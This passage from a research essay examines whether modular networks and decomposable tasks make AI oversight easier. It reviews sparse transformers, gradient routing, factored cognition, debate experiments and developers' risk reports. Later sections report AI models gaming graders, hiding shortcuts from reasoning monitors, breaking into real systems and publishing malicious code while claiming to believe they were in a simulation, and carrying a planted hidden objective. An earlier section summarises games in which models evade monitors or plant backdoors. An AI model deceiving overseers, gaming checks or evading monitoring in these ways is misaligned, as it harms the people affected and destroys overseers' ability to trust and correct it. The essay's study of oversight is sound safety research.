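They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in code should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could do it accurately while every other component was fixed at its average activation. At the same overall prediction error, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary, dense model. Disabling a task's circuit while leaving the rest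 of the model intact severely damaged performance on that task.

Part of this difference comes from the counting method. The researchers removed components and counted every nonzero weight between the rest, so a dense circuit has more connections than a sparse one with the same number of components. Still, anyone trying to understand a circuit has to account for those connections, and the quotation-mark circuit has only nine. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records which type it is, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text.

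The researchers also used a second circuit to predict mistakes. The model determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two among 200 give only 0.01. From this, the researchers correctly predicted that the model would fail on long lists. They could also cause errors by placing an unmatched bracket in a comment. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so a sparse model can help an overseer find faults in a model that is harder to read.

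These explanations cover only what the components do in particular tasks. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Six of the channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without already knowing the task. They chose circuits that seemed simple, and each took about a day of work. At that rate, one person would need about 40 years to explain 10,000 behaviours. This is similar to the objection to Filan that the labour would grow with the size of the network.

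*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the weights remaining in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. This could help automate some of the work of interpreting a network.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Larger models achieve a better balance of ability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They don't expect this method to produce competitive models.

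They also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small networks that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. A test on a second task had a weaker effect. If the approach scales, developers could build a sparse stand-in for a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception, and keep the dense model for ordinary use.

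### Confining knowledge to chosen parameters

Developers who know what they want to separate can also choose the boundary themselves. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by controlling which parts of a network learn from which data. During training, a program works backwards from the error to calculate how each component contributed to it. Gradient routing multiplies each step of this calculation by a number:

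$$\tilde{g}_v=\sum_{u}\alpha_{vu}\,\tilde{g}_u\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Here $\tilde{g}_v$ is the error signal that reaches component $v$, the sum covers the components $u$ that use its output, and $\alpha_{vu}$ depends on the training example. Setting $\alpha_{vu}$ to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 0 blocks learning along that path. The choice of $\alpha_{vu}$ does not change the network's output on the example.

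In a model with 28 million parameters, the researchers confined what it learned from stories about forests and trees to extra neurons, which they deleted after training. When they had labels for only some of these stories, this method removed the knowledge better than leaving the labelled stories out of training. But the more data they routed, the worse the model became on other stories.

They also tried to remove knowledge of viruses from a model with 700 million parameters by routing 20 words or word fragments, such as "virus" and "RNA". Deleting the chosen neurons increased prediction error by 1.69 nats on texts about biological hazards and by 1.94 on general text. The coupling ratio was about 1.15, so the deletion damaged the rest of the model more than its target. The researchers then retrained the model briefly on general text and tried to restore the hazardous knowledge with two examples.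 Afterward, error was still 0.18 nats higher on the hazardous texts but only 0.03 higher on general text, a ratio of about 0.18. The knowledge was partly separate, but this became visible only after the retraining.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. To remove knowledge of biology, for example, they reserve some neurons and attention heads for it and train on three kinds of text:

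- On text labelled as biology, the whole network runs, but only the reserved parameters learn.
- On text labelled as something else, the reserved parameters are off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- On unlabelled text, the whole network runs and learns.

Unlabelled biology text mostly changes the reserved parameters too. Cloud and colleagues had proposed an explanation, which they call *absorption*. Once the reserved parameters can predict biology text, they reduce the error on unlabelled examples as well, which leaves less error for training to correct by changing other parameters.

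Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a model of 64 million parameters trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens (words or parts of words). After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. Filtering out the labelled Spanish before training would have left the model to learn from all 144 million unlabelled tokens. The leakage of unlabelled Spanish into the remaining parameters decreased as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

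In a more realistic test, the researchers removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then tried to teach it again. The model needed 350 training steps to match one that had never lost the knowledge, the same number as a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model whose knowledge had been suppressed after training, using a common method, needed only 50 steps. An overseer can use relearning speed as a check, because quick relearning suggests that the knowledge was hidden rather than removed. Training with their method took about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same performance on general text.

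Here the developer chooses a boundary that matches the knowledge to remove, the kind of match that Altenberg says matters. This may explain why routing was useful but Golechha and colleagues' arbitrary groups did not specialise. However, the method creates only the boundaries someone specifies, so it can't confine a harmful ability that nobody has labelled. A user could also supply the removed information in a prompt.

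The same approach may work without training a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies it to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many blocks called experts. The method trains some experts only on hazardous text and the others only on general text, so developers can then remove the experts trained on hazardous text. But the attention layers and other shared parameters stay frozen, so any hazardous knowledge stored there would remain.

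### Steering an agent with few labels

Cloud and colleagues also used gradient routing in an experiment on scalable oversight. An agent moved around a five-by-five grid with two final squares, a diamond and a ghost. The researchers wanted it to reach the diamond, but they could see which square it had reached in only some episodes. The agent could tell in advance whether each square was being observed.

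Ordinary rewards failed in this situation. The overseer penalised the agent for reaching an observed ghost but had to reward it for reaching any unobserved square, so the agent learned to avoid observed ghosts and go to nearby unobserved ones.

For the routed version, the researchers gave the agent separate modules for diamonds and ghosts. When they could see the final square, only the matching module learned from the episode. When they couldn't, the whole network learned as usual. After training, they used only the diamond module, and the agent generally headed for diamonds even when nobody was observing. With 5% of squares observed, it did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with six times as much observation.

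This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that internal separateness can help an overseer with limited information. It also illustrates a problem with overseeing behaviour alone, because the agent behaved well exactly where the overseer could see. But the task was very simple, and the overseer knew in advance which two behaviours to separate. The method also requires the agent to keep working when one of its modules is missing, and Cloud and colleagues say this does not hold in general.

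### Comparisons at equal capability

To show that separateness makes a network easier to check, researchers have to compare networks of equal ability. Otherwise, the modular network might be easier to check only because it does less. Soligo and colleagues' modular agents, for example, had far fewer parameters and performed worse. The experiments compare as follows:

| Experiment | Largest network | Gain for a check | Cost | Equal ability? |
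|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on links between groups (Golechha and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters | Circuits 38% smaller in a small image classifier | Worse performance in the largest model | Roughly, for the image classifier |
| Penalty on distance (Soligo and colleagues) | Two hidden layers of 32 neurons | Disabling a module mainly affects one axis | 0.8% to 12.5% less success; 17% longer training | No |
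| Sparse weights (Gao and colleagues) | Tens of millions of nonzero parameters | Circuits 16 times smaller; correct predictions of mistakes | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Yes, by prediction error |
| Gradient routing (Cloud and colleagues) | 700 million parameters | Removal of knowledge; steering with few labels | Worse performance on other text | No |
| Selective gradient masking (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million parameters | Removal that is hard to reverse | 5% to 6% more computation | Yes, by error on general text |

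The sparse transformer experiments provide the cleanest comparison, but they vary the number of connections rather than separateness. A network can have few connections and still have no groups, like a long chain. The image classifier experiments vary separateness more directly, and the circuits also shrank, though by much less. Shilov and colleagues compared models with the same error on general text and found that masking removed more biology knowledge than filtering did. This shows that a well-chosen boundary makes removal more effective, but not that it makes the model's remaining behaviour easier to judge.

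None of these experiments tested whether an overseer catches more errors in the work of a more separable network than in the work of an equally able but less separable one. The gridworld experiment comes closest, but its overseer chose which module to use and did not have to judge any work.

The effect of scale on these results is also unclear. Leakage fell as models grew, and larger sparse models offered a better balance between ability and interpretability. But the billion-parameter model with a modularity penalty got worse without becoming more specialised. The smallest model in which Han and colleagues found partly separate domains is 24 times larger, and it developed them without such a penalty.

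## Experiments on oversight that splits the work

Researchers have directly tested whether tasks can be split up by giving people or models small pieces of a problem and checking whether the combined result is right. This worked extremely well for a puzzle in which each piece needs only a short, complete description of the current position, but poorly for ordinary programming problems. Other experiments improved a weak judge's verdicts without splitting the task, so separable tasks can't be the only reason oversight succeeds.

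### Ten minutes per person

The non-profit research organisation Ought (2018) set out to test what it called *factored cognition*. This meant dividing the thinking behind a hard question into small pieces that people could do and supervise without knowing the overall problem.

In one of these experiments, 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical puzzles that require writing a short program (Goldhaber and Evans, *Solving Math Problems by Relay*). Each player had ten minutes, then handed the code and a shared document of notes to someone who had never seen the problem. The players started 40 problems and solved four.

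A programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each problem. The relay's players spent a combined 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem, so lack of time doesn't fully explain the low success rate. They spread their time unevenly, and 15 of the problems had chains of five people or fewer. But even if all four solutions came from the 25 longer chains, the success rate for those chains would be only 16%. Goldhaber and Evans caution that the players were inexperienced and that nobody ran a rigorous comparison with solo work.

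The players' accounts suggest why the pieces were hard to separate. One player sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and needed the full ten minutes to read it. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job. For example, one problem needed a fast test for prime numbers, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. But finding a bug often required understanding both the problem and the code. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on a program for almost seven hours without fixing a mistake in one line.

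Ought (2020) also tested whether people could judge an argument in pieces. The arguments supported claims about film reviews, and each participant saw one step without the review or the other steps. When participants saw only the main claim, they did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. With one or two levels of supporting argument, the combined judgements beat chance. This is evidence that people can find flaws in an argument when each of them sees only one step. But the judgements varied so much that the result depended on how the researchers combined them, so the method needs careful tuning and would be hard to rely on when nobody knows the right answer.

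### Wentworth's criticism

John Wentworth, who mentored the AI Safety Camp team that studied modularity, has argued against making this kind of splitting, or *problem factorisation*, the main strategy for alignment. He accepts that some problems split well, such as manufacturing on an assembly line. But a general strategy has to work for every subproblem, and a single essential subproblem that doesn't split well can make the whole project fail. If a project has 1,000 essential subproblems and each has a 99.9% chance of splitting well, the chance that all of them do is about 37%.

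Wentworth also expects bad ideas to spread through a large tree of workers. A worker near the bottom might ignore the assigned question and send up an urgent, persuasive and false message. Workers above pass on whatever seems most important, so the messages that reach the top tend to be those that seem most important at each level, even if they are false. If a million workers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing such a message, about 100 will enter the tree, even if everyone means well.

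Much of Wentworth's evidence comes from human organisations, and critics replied that these fail largely because their members want different things, a problem that a tree of copies of one well-meaning person would not have. Wentworth answered that start-ups of about 20 people with a shared goal still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant described a shared house during the pandemic, where the housemates trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating rules about infection risk. They saved most of that time by charging each person for the risk they took, because everyone could then see how much an outing affected the others. Even people with the same goals need some way to learn how their work affects everyone else's.

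Others pointed out that copies of a model could devote 99% of their labour to coordination and checking, which no company could afford. Wentworth replied that designing such a system might be as hard as the alignment problem. A defender of Ought added that small groups of people were never likely to solve very hard problems without better tools or much larger trees, so their failures are weak evidence against the approach. That defence is fair, but it also means these experiments could not have refuted factored cognition.

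Adding people does not always make up for weaker individual ability. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of course material on task decomposition, gives the example of a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a large online team of amateurs, even though grandmasters helped coordinate them. One game is weak evidence, but it suggests that some tasks depend on judgement about the whole problem.

### A million moves without an error

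In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used copies of a single model as workers, which removed the problem of conflicting interests. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves.

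A model that makes one error per thousand moves sounds reliable, but its chance of completing a million moves without an error is

$$0.999^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-1000}$$

or about 1 in $10^{434}$. To avoid this, the researchers made every move a separate task:

1. A new call to the model receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model returns the next move and the resulting position.
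3. A program discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens.
4. The program requests more answers until one has three more votes than any other.
5. The winning position goes to the next call.

If the correct answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

where $k$ is the required lead. With $p = 0.999$, a lead of two gives about a 35% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The system made every move correctly, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning.

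Voting at every move works because a mistake affects only one small task before the system catches it, much as Hora loses only one subassembly when he is interrupted. Voting on longer sequences would be far less useful, because if each call had to make 10,000 moves, only about one call in 22,000 would get them all right.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which was not quite true. For a few moves, the model made far more mistakes than usual for no obvious reason, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long and badly formatted answers removed many of these shared errors. Voting lowers accuracy when most copies make the same mistake. If the model is right only 40% of the time on some step, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a correct result to about 23%.

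The Towers of Hanoi is also an unusually favourable case. The position of the 20 disks records everything about earlier moves that still matters. The players in the relay had no such record, so they had to read ten pages of notes. The strategy determines a single correct move in each position, so a program can count votes by checking whether answers are identical. In open-ended work, two good answers may look completely different, and a step can seem right until a later one shows it was wrong.

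Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy themselves to test whether models could carry out a plan rather than devise one. In preliminary experiments, models also chose how to split up multiplications of large numbers, with promising results. It remains an open question whether there are important problems that nobody can split this finely.

The experiment is strong evidence that splitting can make work reliable, but the voters were copies of the worker, so it did not involve a weaker overseer judging a stronger model. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that small tasks would make models easier to audit and give them fewer chances to collude. But a worker that sees only one move can't notice that the overall plan is harmful, so someone would still have to judge the plan.

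### How the odds change with the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did study weaker overseers. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to maintain it:

- In *Mafia*, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy among them.
- In *Debate*, the judge is the overseer and the two debaters are its opponents.
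- In *Backdoor Code*, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another inspects the program.
- In *Wargames*, a model plays an AI system trying to escape from a company, and another plays its monitor.

The researchers gave each model separate Elo scores for playing the overseer and the opponent. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and it predicts that the overseer wins with probability

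$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

where $E_G$ is the overseer's score and $E_H$ is the opponent's. A player 400 points behind is expected to win one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues then estimated how these scores change with general ability, which they measured by the models' ratings on a public leaderboard.

They used the results to study *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply. For a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, and the best number of stages, they estimated these chances of success:

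| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

These figures are projections from fitted lines, not observed win rates. Debate has by far the highest figure, but this doesn't show that it is the most effective method, because a judge who flips a coin would succeed 50% of the time, while random players almost never win the other games. Debate's 51.7% is only 3.4% of the way from guessing to perfect judgement.

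The fitted lines are more informative. In debate, stronger models were better judges but hardly better debaters. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped attackers more than inspectors, mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. They were no better at hiding the backdoors that did work.

None of the games compared an overseer who judged the whole with one who judged separate pieces. The nested estimates also assume that the stages are independent. But if the first overseer misses a fault in a model, that model might be worse at finding the same fault in its successor.

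### A critic for a judge who sees everything

In many early experiments on debate, the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. Debate may have helped there simply because the debaters quoted useful evidence. But *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) reports no improvement from debate among people who had only limited time with the passage.

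*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, removes this explanation by showing the judge the whole problem and the proposed answer. A strong model answers a question and defends its answer. A second copy of the model acts as a critic, which may agree or disagree, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. These verdicts could serve as rewards in training. The paper compares this setup with *consultancy*, in which the strong model defends its answer without a critic.

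The experiment used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles about patterns in grids, all of which a computer can mark. The judge's score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Solved alone (stronger model, judge) | Change in judge's score with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Grids | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 |
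| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

With simpler instructions, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

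A common argument for scalable oversight is that checking an answer is easier than producing it. This was true for all the stronger models, but the critic helped in only three of the five pairs. Those three differed from the other two in that the critic could recognise correct answers better than the judge could alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the gpt-oss pair, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

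The critic's opening statement produced the whole gain, and later rebuttals rarely changed a verdict. On the programming problems, a second consultant didn't help as much as the critic, so the gain there came from independent criticism and not just from more text.

A good criticism can isolate one piece of a problem, even though the experiment didn't split the problems up. If a critic gives an input that makes a program fail, the judge can check that case without understanding the rest of the program, but would need confidence in the whole program to approve it. Task decomposability may therefore help overseers reject bad work more than it helps them accept good work. Consistent with this, the critic reduced wrongful approvals by 7 to 10 percentage points in the three successful pairs and left wrongful rejections roughly unchanged.

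### Agreement between the experts

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models should argue at all. They selected 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In the debate condition, each model had to defend its original answer. In the collaborative condition, the models looked for the specific point behind their disagreement and could change their minds. A much weaker model then chose the final answer.

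| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger of the two models alone | 64.6% |

Exactly one of the two models was right on each question, so a judge who picked between their answers at random would score 50%, and debate scored no higher. Collaboration scored above 50%, but slightly below what a judge would get by always trusting the stronger model.

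The two models reached agreement at least 96% of the time. In the cases Jiang and colleagues examined, the judge then accepted their joint answer at least 99.5% of the time. The models mostly settled the question themselves, and the judge added very little. Narrowing a dispute to one point might give a weak judge a piece small enough to check, but this experiment can't show that it did. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are honest. Two models with a shared reason to mislead could agree on a false answer, and a judge this deferential would accept it.

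### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments with 507 people and several language models. The questions were about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters knew more about the subjects than the people judging them, but had no secret documents.

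The share of people who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. Consultancy produced no gain, with 51.3% correct before and 48.8% after. The researchers chose about half of the participants because they held a mistaken general belief about the topic, so debate changed the minds of some people who started out wrong.

This result is encouraging but weaker than it sounds. The debate group started below 50%, so people who answered at random the second time would also have improved. The percentages imply a group of about 92 people, too few for 57.6% to be significantly better than guessing. The consultancy group started almost ten points higher and had less room to improve. Combining the votes of several people who had read a debate worked better, reaching 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted more. Discussion after the debate did not significantly improve the result.

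The results for language models varied. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance. A developer therefore can't assume that a debate format that helps people will also help an automated judge. The experiment doesn't show that people are better judges in general, because several of these models, unlike the people, could already answer most of the questions correctly.

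### Which explanation fits?

A separable task, access to hidden information, opposition between models and the relative ease of checking could each explain why oversight works. The experiments differ in how well they can tell these explanations apart:

| Experiment | What the comparison varied | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Judging arguments (Ought) | How much of an argument people saw, one step each | Separate steps helped, but they also supplied information about a hidden review |
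| Towers of Hanoi (Meyerson and colleagues) | Size of each task, in theory and in comparison with earlier attempts | Splitting and voting helped when each step had a known state |
| Critic for a weak judge (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*) | Whether there was a critic, with nothing hidden | Hidden information isn't necessary, and ease of checking isn't sufficient |
| Collaborative resolution (Jiang and colleagues) | Whether models had to oppose each other | Opposition isn't necessary if the models are honest |
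| People judging debates (Carro and colleagues) | Two opposing models or one advocate | Opposition may help people |

The July and October experiments used different judges, which may explain why their results seem to conflict over the value of opposition. When Jiang and colleagues tried stronger judges, debate did about three points better than collaboration. A judge may need a certain level of ability to learn anything from an argument between experts.

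The models in these experiments were also told to argue but not trained to win, so the experiments don't test the incentives that the theory of debate relies on. Carro and colleagues describe two 2026 studies that did train debaters. In one, accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate training reduced *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task. Having an opponent may therefore matter more during training than when a judge decides a single debate.

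No experiment here varied how separable a task was while keeping the judge, the critic and the available information the same. Researchers could do this with programs, putting a bug inside one function in half of them and making two functions fail only when used together in the other half. If a critic helped the judge equally with both kinds of bug, separability would not explain the benefit.

None of these experiments measured the models' internals, so they can't show whether internal decomposability made any difference. Some of the models, including gpt-oss and Gemma, have public weights, so researchers could repeat the experiments with those models and measure their coupling ratios.

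## What the oversight of deployed models relies on

Companies that deploy AI models have to judge whether the models behave as intended, though nobody has settled how separable the networks are. In 2026, they relied mainly on what the models did and wrote. Evidence from inside the networks played a small part in the published assessments. Independent reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

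### The evidence in system cards and risk reports

Developers draw on four kinds of evidence, and none of them requires a network to have separate modules:

| Evidence | What the overseer examines | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Actions in situations that researchers construct | The model behaves the same way in real use |
| Written reasoning | The text a model writes while working towards an answer | The steps that matter appear in the text |
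| Monitoring | Actions and transcripts from real use, training and tests | Harm is visible in the pieces the monitor sees |
| Internal evidence | Activations, through probes or features | Something relevant is readable from the activations |

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) report a typical behavioural test, in which Google's newest model did not sabotage safety monitoring in situations built to tempt it. They also report that, in rare cases during training, the model tried to game its grading. The longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also covers monitoring, and its alignment assessment checks for cheating and for actions beyond what the user asked.

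The most explicit published argument is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which uses eight claims to conclude that the company's models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. None of the claims is about the structure of the network. The most important is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, the support for this claim is mostly that the models do poorly on tests of such skills, including reasoning without writing the steps down.

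Evidence from inside the models has a supporting role. Mowshowitz mentions one internal technique, NLA, which gives some reassurance that the models do not secretly recognise when researchers are testing them. In an earlier report, Anthropic called its interpretability investigations "exploratory" and gave them about a page, alongside sections on sabotage and on whether written reasoning is faithful. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview has sections on monitoring during training and on how well the model can keep secrets.

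This emphasis on behaviour is at odds with the August report's own definition of misalignment, which Mowshowitz quotes. Under that definition, misalignment is a property of a computation, so a model that schemes within a single forward pass is misaligned even if its output looks harmless. A computation is misaligned if a reasonable person would object to it with full understanding, perhaps gained through interpretability tools that do not exist yet. Anthropic is therefore trying to assess something internal with mostly external evidence. Separable networks might help with assessing the computation itself, but the current assessments do not depend on them.

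### Scanning transcripts

Monitoring depends on task decomposability, because a monitor usually judges one transcript or action at a time. Anthropic tested this on a large scale after Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident there, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages:

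1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts.
2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts.

The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Its first stage was able to remove 98% of the transcripts because internet access leaves a recognisable sign in a single transcript. The scan would be much less useful against harm that comes from combining several harmless-looking transcripts. The incidents were missed earlier simply because nobody had examined the transcripts that contained them. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic began looking only after similar events at OpenAI.

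Anthropic also argues that a model attempting serious harm would probably have to try repeatedly, which would give the monitors many chances to catch it. Suppose a monitor has a 20% chance of catching any one attempt. If its chances of catching each attempt are independent, it will catch at least one of 20 attempts about 99% of the time. But if anything that hides one attempt also hides the others, the chance of catching at least one is still 20%. Separate checks likewise add little protection if they share a weakness, as with correlated evidence in a safety case.

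### Written reasoning as an interface

Written reasoning lets an overseer read some of the model's intermediate steps without interpreting activations. Important steps might appear there because of how transformers are designed. While a model produces one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. When the model processes later tokens, it can use activations stored at earlier positions, but a result in the last layer can return to the first layer only as a written token.

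Long chains of reasoning therefore have to pass through the text. If a model has 60 layers and each can perform one step, a chain of 600 dependent steps has to pass through written tokens at least nine times. Each token also carries little information, at most about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000, while the residual stream contains thousands of numbers.

A transformer that reasons in text resembles a nearly decomposable system, with forward passes as the parts and text as a narrow link between them. But every such transformer has this structure, however tangled its weights are. The structure also guarantees less than an overseer needs, because a harmful decision that takes only a few steps doesn't have to appear in the text, and the text may not describe the computation accurately.

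One of the cybersecurity incidents shows that what a model writes can be misleading. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code on PyPI, a public site that supplies most Python software. According to Anthropic, the model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, although there was clear evidence that it was not and its actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make the real setting clearer, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic names two alignment problems behind the incidents, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

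A monitor that looked only for stated malicious intent might not have flagged the simulation story. An overseer can find the problem by comparing the reasoning with the actions and the surroundings, but this requires judging how they fit together as well as checking each one separately.

### The Gemini 4 training accident

Training can also weaken the link between what a model writes and what it does. Google found an example in an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts, such as exploiting a grading flaw instead of solving the task, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

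Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's report. Over the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

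Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the beginning of training, and that the 26% increase applies to their number:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

On these assumptions, the number of silent shortcuts quadrupled. An overseer who tracked only the model's vocabulary would have wrongly concluded that the problem was disappearing.

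The same weights produce the reasoning and the solution, so pressure on one can change the other. But penalising the model for discussing shortcuts changed what it said in its reasoning much more than it changed whether it took them. If the two had been tightly linked, the penalty might also have stopped the shortcuts. This kind of separateness is bad for oversight. A developer may want a model's knowledge of viruses to be separate from its other abilities, but should want its account of its actions to be closely tied to those actions.

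The accident also resembles retroactivity in cells, where connecting a second part changes how the first behaves. An overseer can read a model's reasoning without changing it, but training that rewards or punishes the content of that reasoning will change how the model reasons. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The risk extends beyond Google, since Mowshowitz lists grading pressure on written reasoning among the problems in Anthropic's August report.

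Google's figures describe text and behaviour, so they do not show what changed inside the network. In a more modular model, reasoning and actions might have stayed better aligned, or training might have separated them more easily. Researchers could test which is true by applying the same penalty to equally capable models that differ in modularity.

### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR tentatively agreed that the risk was low as of July. Its main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than the success of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's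 methods would detect a higher risk.

This weakens the claim that decomposability explains present success. If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, the absence of one is weak evidence about the quality of oversight, let alone about why the oversight worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak model has a 99% chance of causing no catastrophe in a year under good oversight and a 98% chance under poor oversight. A year without a catastrophe then raises the odds that oversight was good by only about 1%. If the chances for a stronger model were 99% and 50%, the same year would nearly double those odds.

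A defender of the conjecture could reply that the models are poor at covert planning for a structural reason, perhaps because long chains of reasoning have to pass through text. This narrow link between parts of the computation would then be one reason for the low risk. But the link comes from the design shared by all such transformers, so it would not show that training had produced separate modules. It could also become less useful as models learn to do more within a single forward pass.

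The eight claims in Anthropic's argument are hard to check separately. Mowshowitz notes that, by Anthropic's own account, many of them would fail if the claim that the models lack strong covert capabilities were false. For instance, passing a behavioural test is much weaker evidence if the model can recognise the test and behave well only there, and more tests of the same kind would not fix this.

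### Looking for planted objectives

In ordinary use, nobody knows for certain whether a model has a hidden objective. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting one and asking investigators to find it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated scoring systems used in training would reward, even when that meant exploiting their mistakes. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes where it did not belong, because it had learned that such systems scored this highly. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not.

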